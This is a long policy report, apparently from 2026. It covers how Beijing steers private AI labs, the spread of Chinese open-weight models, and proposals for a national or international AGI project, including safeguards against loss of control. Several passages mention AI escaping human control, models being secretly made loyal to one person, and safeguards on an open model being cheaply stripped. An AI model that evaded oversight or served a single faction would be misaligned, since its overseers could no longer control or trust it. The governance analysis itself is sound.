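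But a large lead also weakens the case against a short wait. Suppose American developers were six months ahead and each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days. They could go through two waits before China caught up, and probably more, because they would keep working with their older models during each wait. A permanent ban would outlast the lead, so it would need China's agreement from early on. China might well refuse to freeze a race it was losing unless it got something in return, such as access to American chips. The Soviet Union, then behind in the nuclear race, had a similar reason to reject the Baruch Plan.

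## China: private labs under state direction, and models anyone can download

Any agreed limit on frontier training would have to cover China's developers, most of which are also private companies. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) compete much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese state owns little of them but directs them far more closely than the US government directs American developers. These companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which neither they nor any government can then take back.

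### How Beijing directs companies it doesn't own

Since 2023, companies offering a chatbot to the Chinese public have in practice had to pass a security assessment and file their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator focuses mostly on political content, but it must approve a model before launch, so officials already share authority over releases inside China. This meets the stricter test for soft nationalization, which no American law on frontier AI meets. The rule doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research or offers only abroad.

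In October 2026 the government added a second kind of registration, for exports of AI technology. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by October 22. The two companies can now release models openly and license them for use overseas.

The regulator also investigates how companies handle data. In September it was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, a model made by their American competitor Anthropic, according to a Gizmodo report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

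State shareholdings are usually small. The best-known one dates from 2021, when a state-owned investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Like the golden shares described earlier, this stake brings far more influence than 1% normally would. More recent state investments have mainly supplied money. In March 2025, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) from investors backed by the city of Hangzhou, with no announced veto over its decisions. But a company that loses money and expects to need more funding has good reason to keep such investors happy.

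Procurement gives the state less leverage over labs whose models are free to download. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to help officials with paperwork. Because DeepSeek's weights are free, a district can run the models without becoming a customer DeepSeek depends on. Government orders matter more to companies that sell computing services, which the current five-year plan directs officials to buy, according to the Cairo Review.

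Officials influence training most directly through computing power. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, even though this would make their work harder in the short run. It also pushes large state-owned enterprises to build data centers, and private developers that rent from them depend on the state for capacity.

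### Limits on travel and foreign takeovers

Since early 2026, some leading AI researchers and executives at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September the authorities extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). China had long restricted travel by managers of state enterprises and scientists in sensitive fields, but had rarely restricted people at private technology firms. The new limits aren't a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect.

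A broader regulation took effect on September 15. It allows China to bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

One reason for the travel limits was Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022, moved to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, although Meta is American and Butterfly Effect was by then Singaporean. *Tencent seeks control of Manus* (Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent was in talks by July to become the largest shareholder. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent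 again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

Manus builds products on other companies' models, so its case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a frontier developer. It does show that moving abroad doesn't put a Chinese-founded company out of the government's reach. The government barred Meta from owning Manus, then apparently let a private buyer take Meta's place.

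### Export rules that leave open models almost alone

In the early summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the talks covered both closed and open models, and that officials also considered restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The officials feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need only a filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay in China or never reach the public.

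The draft rules that followed on October 16 were much milder. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code but only restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. While the ministry finishes the list, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or transfer control of it to a foreign owner.

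Open-weight models avoid most of these restrictions. The ministry's spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get nearly automatic licenses, and that the controls wouldn't cover technology already in the public domain (CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026)). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

The American order on Fable 5 cut off a service whose weights never left Anthropic's servers, while the Chinese draft covers transfers of the underlying technology but not services. China's distinction makes more technical sense, because a company can stop serving a customer but can't retrieve a file it has handed over. Yet the draft would let a company release its weights to everyone more easily than it could sell a listed technology to one foreign buyer.

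The exemption may not last. A general-purpose model that can write malicious code could arguably count as banned technology, and officials will learn from the registration system what companies plan to send abroad. They could probably block the next powerful open release under existing law.

### Why Beijing has not seized its developers

The Cairo Review describes China's approach as "state steering" and explains it partly by the damage a state takeover of AI companies would do. Chinese developers depend on a small number of excellent engineers, who have other options and expect to share in a company's success. The companies also release new versions quickly in response to customers and rivals. A state laboratory that lost its best people and had to wait for ministries to approve its plans could fall behind even with more computing power. China's policy documents emphasize better pay, easier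 movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests officials understand the problem.

The other reason is that seizing the labs would give the Chinese government little power it doesn't already have. It can already decide whether a chatbot is released, restrict chip purchases, keep a founder in the country and cancel a foreign takeover. American officials would have more use for formal ownership, because they would need several new laws, and perhaps a crisis to get them passed, to gain the same powers.

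The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, gives private companies a more secure legal position. It describes them as an important part of the socialist market economy, promises them equal treatment, limits improper seizure of their assets by local officials and encourages capable firms to lead national research projects. It also requires them to follow the Communist Party's leadership. The law would do little to protect them from a decision by the country's top leaders, because Chinese courts answer to the party. But it is evidence that those leaders want investors and founders to keep building companies.

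They had a recent reason to offer that reassurance. In November 2020, regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. A long campaign against technology companies followed, and their shares lost much of their value. But in February 2025, President Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Alibaba's cofounder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

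### Could Beijing take over its labs overnight?

American officials and analysts often assume that it could. The Cairo Review calls this assumption partly true but mostly misleading, and the answer depends on which power is in question.

Officials could probably take control of a model in a day, because most of a developer's staff and offices are in China and few executives would refuse a direct order to hand over the weights. The government could also stop a release or impose new terms of use almost immediately, as the Ant Group case suggests.

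But a frontier model becomes outdated within months, so the government would also need the next one. The travel limits would help, since a Chinese researcher who disliked working for the state couldn't easily join a laboratory in California. In this respect Beijing is better placed than the US government was with DuPont, which left Hanford. Still, a researcher who can't leave the country can quit or do the minimum. Bloomberg's reporting, as InternetUA summarizes it, suggests that the travel limits may already push ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. A sudden takeover would give them a stronger reason to leave.

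The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to harsher measures:

- One company becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance.
- An AI model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan.
- American laboratories reach a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
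- Developers come to rely on foreign data centers or capital in ways Beijing won't accept.

Even then, it would probably begin with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and partnerships with state enterprises. The fourth condition may be the closest to being met, given how much Mythos alarmed Chinese officials. Beijing responded by calling the companies in for talks and drafting an export list.

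The Cairo Review also found no evidence that Chinese laboratories, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, were deeply involved in military work. This finding may be out of date for Zhipu, since a House report from November has an annex on the company and the Chinese military's cyber force. Private ownership doesn't prevent military work in either country.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional advisory commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign competitors for access to their best products. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Publishing weights helps companies that are short of chips, because users abroad can run the models on their own computers. China's cabinet, the State Council,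 has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that Chinese frontier AI was about seven months behind America's overall. The lag seems shorter in hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

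The best open-weight models come from China, but Western companies publish weights as well. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

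A lag in months is a rough measure of how far ahead the leaders are. If models now improve twice as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, then seven months now brings as much progress as fourteen months did then. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

The lag also doesn't show whether the trailing model is dangerous. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and break-ins at several South Korean banks are a good reason to do so. They happened within a few days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model that was not considered the world's best.

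Chinese developers may owe some of their progress to American ones. The House committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese firms using fake accounts to collect American models' answers, which supports Anthropic's complaint about distillation. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, American companies could widen the gap by guarding access more carefully. Zhipu's hacking model is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, although Zhipu could have learned from other American models of similar ability.

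### Chinese models inside American companies

On November 20 two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation called *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how common these models are. In the parts of the House report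 that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers, the chairmen don't accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

The chairmen compare the trend to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove it. They warn that replacing Chinese models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They want the models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

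The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but Qwen would keep working on Airbnb's servers if Alibaba disappeared. The chairmen themselves accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, which is a substantial job but a much smaller one than rebuilding a phone network.

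Two of their other concerns are more serious. A model may contain hidden weaknesses or biases that ordinary tests miss, and companies can rename and modify it until customers no longer know where it came from. Businesses could also come to depend on getting new models for free. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses, and Beijing could stop the releases altogether.

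Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right about costs, since price is one of the main reasons businesses chose these models.

### What happens to control after a download

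Publishing a model's weights affects the six powers very differently.

| Power | While only the developer has the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the developer | Shareholders | No change |
| Permitting training | The developer, unless a government steps in | No change for the next large model, but anyone can retrain the published one |
| Deciding release | The developer, or officials who can order a shutdown | Nobody can withdraw that version |
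| Setting terms of use | The developer, which can cut off users | Only a license, which works on companies that fear a lawsuit |
| Holding and inspecting the model | The developer and those it chooses | Anyone |
| Taking the income | The developer | Shared with any company that runs the model for others |

The developer's safety training doesn't last long either. According to the House committee, someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Running a very large model takes more hardware, but it doesn't require a national laboratory. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fit on thirteen chips, which a criminal group could rent by the hour.

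Governments keep some power over lawful users. If Congress banned Chinese models from federal contracts, most contractors would obey, and cloud companies could refuse to host specific models. Such measures could change what Airbnb does without affecting a hacker who has already downloaded the model. China's exemption for technology in the public domain reflects the same limit. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available to download when the draft rules appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and no later version of the rules can undo that release.

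Thousands of people can modify Qwen, but none of them could have trained it from scratch on their own computers. Training a new frontier model still requires the chips and skilled staff of a large developer, which a government can find and supervise. That will probably remain true for as long as more computing power produces better models, even as older models become cheap to match.

### What a state gains by restricting its own companies

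If Washington had kept Mythos off the market permanently, it would have withheld that level of hacking ability from the public for only about five months, until Zhipu published something similar. That time was still valuable, because it let the Project Glasswing partners repair their software first. A restriction on one country's companies is therefore best understood as a delay, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. A government that wanted to prevent a capability from spreading would need other countries to restrict their developers too, which is why serious proposals for a treaty include China.

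Restrictions can also push customers to foreign suppliers, as five senators warned after the Fable 5 shutdown. Chinese open-weight models particularly attract these customers, according to the Cairo Review, because nobody in Washington can switch the models off. An American law that blocked dangerous releases would have the same side effect, though a predictable law would worry customers less than a sudden letter.

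Open models have won Chinese companies users all over the world, and Beijing would lose much of the resulting influence if it adopted the strictest tier of the May proposal and kept the best models at home. With fewer strong open-weight competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic could also charge more and would keep exclusive control of each new capability for longer. The Chinese government therefore has considerable influence over how exclusive American companies' control is, although it owns none of them and can't give them orders.

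For now, that exclusive control applies to the newest models and lasts a few months for each one. Those months may matter a great deal, because a company whose models could do most of its AI research might make more progress in five months than it once made in several years. Its competitors would be downloading a model that predates that progress.

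## Proposals for a single government or international project

Competition between developers limits how long any company has a new capability to itself. A centralized project would remove most of that competition by putting frontier development under a single government-led or international effort. No government is known to have started one, but researchers have designed several in detail, partly because a crisis could suddenly make political leaders want one and leave them little time to plan it.

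Most of the proposals are for projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Forethought, a research organization that has published a series of papers on the subject, defines it as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. This is a demanding definition, and a system that met it would easily count as transformative AI.

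### A US national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. In this scenario the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress approves each major training run.

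The government could take over decisions about training while shareholders kept their companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it is disputed whether the act would allow this in practice. Allied countries would have no vote and no guaranteed access to the models.

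### An allied partnership led by the United States

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out a broader plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies would jointly pay for chips and data centers and train frontier models there. Supporters often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield finds the comparison misleading because CERN's research has little military use. A closer model is the US-led F-35 program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the fighter jets. Allies joined at one of three tiers, based on how much they paid and how much technology they received. The program also became notorious for delays and overspending.

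Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, because equal votes could lead to deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave, which would matter because the United States depends on ASML in the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and on TSMC in Taiwan for chips.

The partnership would begin by training one frontier model as a pilot and would grow if that succeeded. It would allow private training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, until it moved on to the next generation. Companies could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Member countries would use its models through a central service or license local organizations to hold copies. China would have no access to the models,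 but it might receive some test results and evidence that the partnership was not training anything in secret.

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgment, and part of the case for the allied project has since weakened. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that a data center costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", so governments might need to share the cost. But Amazon alone expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026. Since companies have found the money, a government that wanted their willing cooperation would have to offer something else, such as electricity, land or protection against spies.

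### What Intelsat was

Forethought prefers the model of Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes the organization's history. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told regulators that it planned a private satellite system. The US government feared a monopoly that would serve only rich countries. It also wanted a quick success in the space race that would win friends in poorer countries. In 1962 Congress created the company COMSAT to set up a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies and the general public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

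The founding agreement followed two years later. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the US had to win over at least some European governments. If they held out for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so with their support the US could pass these decisions without European votes. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

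American control of Intelsat was easier for the other members to accept because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement committed them all to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fiber-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001.

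### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AGI and includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is even more important to that supply chain, but it would not be a founder because including it would make China less likely to join.

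The project would own its models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop them. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. Countries outside the project that followed the same limit and did not attack anyone would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with members. Like the authority in the Baruch Plan, the project would develop the technology itself while restricting everyone else.

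The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

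The requirement for six of the nine founders to agree would probably restrain the United States more than the two-thirds vote. The draft doesn't specify how to count shares that carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have at least 67.5% of the votes and could meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, but it would still need five other founders to agree. The other founders could block a major decision but couldn't pass one if the United States opposed it.

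A more serious problem is that the training limit is more than ten times the compute needed to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so a company could build a frontier model without permission. The project could lower the limit, but it would then have to inspect much smaller data centers.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology with allies even when it could proceed alone. But governments had paid for much of the satellite research, and AT&T's global system was still a plan, so Intelsat didn't have to take over the work of several successful companies. The promise to renegotiate is also less reliable for AGI. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. If an AGI project gave the United States a growing lead, the other founders might have little left to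 bargain with when negotiating the permanent terms.

### Keeping the companies and spreading the shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave development to one or more companies whose shares are on sale worldwide, including to foreign governments, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any single country (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, but it would still regulate them and could block unsafe products. Anthropic moved a step closer to this model with its public share sale in November 2026.

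Bostrom argues that a US national project would be less fair than it sounds, because about 96% of the world's people are not American. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, higher than Bostrom's rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

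Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the comparison treats a share and a vote as the same kind of thing. A poor American can vote for the government that runs a national project, but the richest 1% of people own nearly half of the world's wealth and would buy most of the shares. Bostrom's point about incentives is better. Chinese or European investors who profit from an American developer have some reason to want it to succeed, which a national project would not give them.

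| | US national project | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The US government controls it and might not own the companies | Governments and companies jointly | Member countries and investors, with 52% for the United States | Shareholders worldwide |
| Who decides | The US government, with an expert board | The United States, after consulting allies | Votes in proportion to shares, with two-thirds rules for major decisions | Shareholders and directors, under government regulation |
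| Can others train frontier models? | Probably not in the US | Yes in law, but they would get the newest chips last | Only with permission, if they are members or want the benefits | Yes, in the version with several companies |
| What outsiders receive | Nothing guaranteed | Perhaps safety information | Access, profits and promises about sovereignty, if they cooperate | The chance to buy shares |

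### One Western project or several?

These designs differ greatly, but all except Bostrom's would concentrate frontier development in one place. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider whether that would be a good idea, comparing one project with several on four points.

**Racing within the West.** A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to skip safety work. But teams inside the project might still compete with one another, and competition between companies has some benefits, since they look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Davidson and Hadshar also thought regulation could reduce the harm from racing. That hope has less support in 2026, because no American law yet makes the leading developers slow down together.

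If a single US project widened the American lead over China, it would leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A US government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project could be easier to secure because it would have fewer computer systems to defend and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar expect centralization to work better against criminals, who would give up if theft became harder, than against the Chinese government, which would increase its efforts. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project even though it was highly centralized and secret.

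A single project would concentrate power. It would control the best AI in the West, with nobody of similar skill outside it to notice abuses. It would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use much weaker ones. It would also work very closely with the president, who can supervise one project more closely than five companies.

The effect on speed matters to both arguments about racing, and a rough calculation shows why it is hard to predict. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that the five leading US developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If better methods make training six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a merged project would get a one-time gain equivalent to about eight months of progress in methods. If bureaucracy and the loss of competition halved the rate at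 which the project found better methods, it would lose that advantage in about seventeen months. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the project could use all that computing power for research, and the companies need much of it to serve customers.

High security would slow the work further. Belfield says that protection against foreign intelligence agencies can involve background checks that ask about finances and sexual preferences, approval for foreign travel, and cramped rooms without windows, personal phones or ordinary office software. Many researchers would dislike these conditions, and foreign citizens might not be allowed to work on the project.

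Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralizing AI development would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is lower than the estimates of many others who study the question. They also think the quality of projects matters more than their number, so a well-run single project with real checks on its power could be much better than five badly regulated companies.

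Davidson and Hadshar reject the claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. OpenAI is far from earning that much, but investors and parent companies fund money-losing developers because they expect much larger revenue later. Davidson and Hadshar also suggest ways to keep a leader from pulling too far ahead, such as requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

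### More projects, more chances of disaster

The most important objection to Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion is that each additional project adds another chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system. If each project independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the risk would be 5% with one project and about 23% with five, because the chance that all five avoided disaster would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

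That increase depends on the projects failing independently. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in those methods could affect all of them or none, and the number of projects would then hardly matter. The calculation also assumes that one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe even if other developers had safe systems of similar ability to defend against it. A single project could also have a much higher risk than 5% if it was badly managed or in a desperate race with China. The objection is still a good reason not to let the number of frontier developers grow without limit, because some are bound to be more careless than others.

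A similar objection applies to theft. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief only needs to break into the one with the weakest defenses. The government could require all the companies to meet the same high standard, as Davidson and Hadshar recommend, but enforcing it would be expensive with five companies and more expensive with twenty.

Critics also point out that a president could put the project under a political ally who didn't understand the dangers, and that no competitor would be left to do the work more carefully. This objection supports Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion, although it has little to do with their main worry about power. It also applies to regulation, since the same president would appoint the regulators, but a bad regulator does less damage when the companies it supervises have their own safety staff.

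### Two fears about power

People who worry about concentrated power disagree about who is most likely to abuse it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about the leading company. When Cotra wrote in June, the top developers were within a few months of one another, but that gap could produce a vast difference in ability if AI began to do most AI research. The police and the military might then need the leader's AI to defend themselves against that same AI, leaving people to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". A company that kept its best models to itself might even develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

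Cotra suggests two rules, both of which would need outside inspectors. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to prevent a chief executive from secretly changing this. The sales rule conflicts with the common safety measure of restricting access to dangerous models. It would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos to everyone in April 2026 or to stop using it. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to share dangerous models only with the government and selected defenders.

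A reader of Cotra's essay replied that nationalization is much more likely and has dangers of its own, because the executive branch could then decide what values the models have. Constitutional limits on a president depend partly on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse to help a president ignore a court ruling or an election result. AI that could do their jobs might obey every order. If a single state project had the only advanced models, it could also secretly make them loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the skill to detect it.

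Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a project gained such a large lead that it could effectively govern the world. It judges a private company the least likely to get that far, because its government has an army and could take over the company first. In 2026, officials got Anthropic to switch off its best models within hours, which supports this view for now. But a government can step in only if it notices the danger in time, and it might not notice a model that a company used only internally.

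On present evidence, the fear of a state monopoly seems better founded. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands because it was independent, but the head of a government project who did the same would probably be fired. A government that took over the leading developer to prevent an abuse of power would give that power to people who already command an army. Cotra's argument is still a good reason to inspect companies closely, and it would be much stronger if one of them pulled far ahead.

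Forethought's answer to both fears is to bring in several democratic governments. Companies would lose control of the technology, and if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. This improves on a national project only if the other members can stop the United States.

### What the proposed safeguards would prevent

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a national project.

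| Safeguard | How it would work | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report dangerous abilities and can dissent without punishment | An unsafe model, and possibly misconduct by managers |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run briefly, but a longer pause needs senior approval | An unsafe model |
| Expert board | Training and internal use need the board's approval | An unsafe model, and reckless leaders |
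| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | An unsafe model, and false reassurance |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for war, theft or a coup inside the project | Conflict, and a takeover by insiders |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Racing with China |
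| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI researchers get and how far they may speed up the work | Loss of human control |

At several points, including before training starts and before employees use the finished model, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board, such as two thirds, would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. A single American project could do so without losing customers to rivals, as a company would, but it would still have to worry about China.

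Most of these safeguards deal with dangerous models and careless managers. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power is largely outside the paper's scope. The plan for responding to a coup assumes that the plotters work inside the project. The suggested response includes military intervention, which the president would order, so it offers much less protection if the president is part of the plot. The president would also appoint the board, probably with Senate confirmation. Inspectors general could investigate abuses and report to Congress, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, as well as a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June.

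Protecting against a president would require giving some control to people outside the executive branch. Forethought's international plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country a switch that could turn off the data centers. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of them agreed. These measures depend on technology that may not be ready. A model has to be decrypted while it runs, so whoever controls the building might copy it then unless the chips prevented this.

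Davidson and Hadshar suggest a simpler limit on a domestic project: it would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then give many private companies access to models almost as good as its best. The companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them, so the project would have less power over the public, and outsiders would know roughly what its AI could do. However, a future government could cancel the arrangement, and would be most tempted to when the models became powerful enough to matter.

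### What governments are building now

The largest US government program that resembles any of these designs is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is supposed to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data, and double the productivity of American research within a decade (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). The program's American Science Cloud will host and distribute models and data (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*). By October 2026 the program included 297 research projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

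Genesis applies AI to scientific research and to the Energy Department's own operations. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* gives examples such as simulations of the electricity grid and computer models that speed up reactor design. It also finds that ordinary language models won't be enough for these tasks, so the program will need specialized ones. This work is very different from training a general-purpose frontier model.

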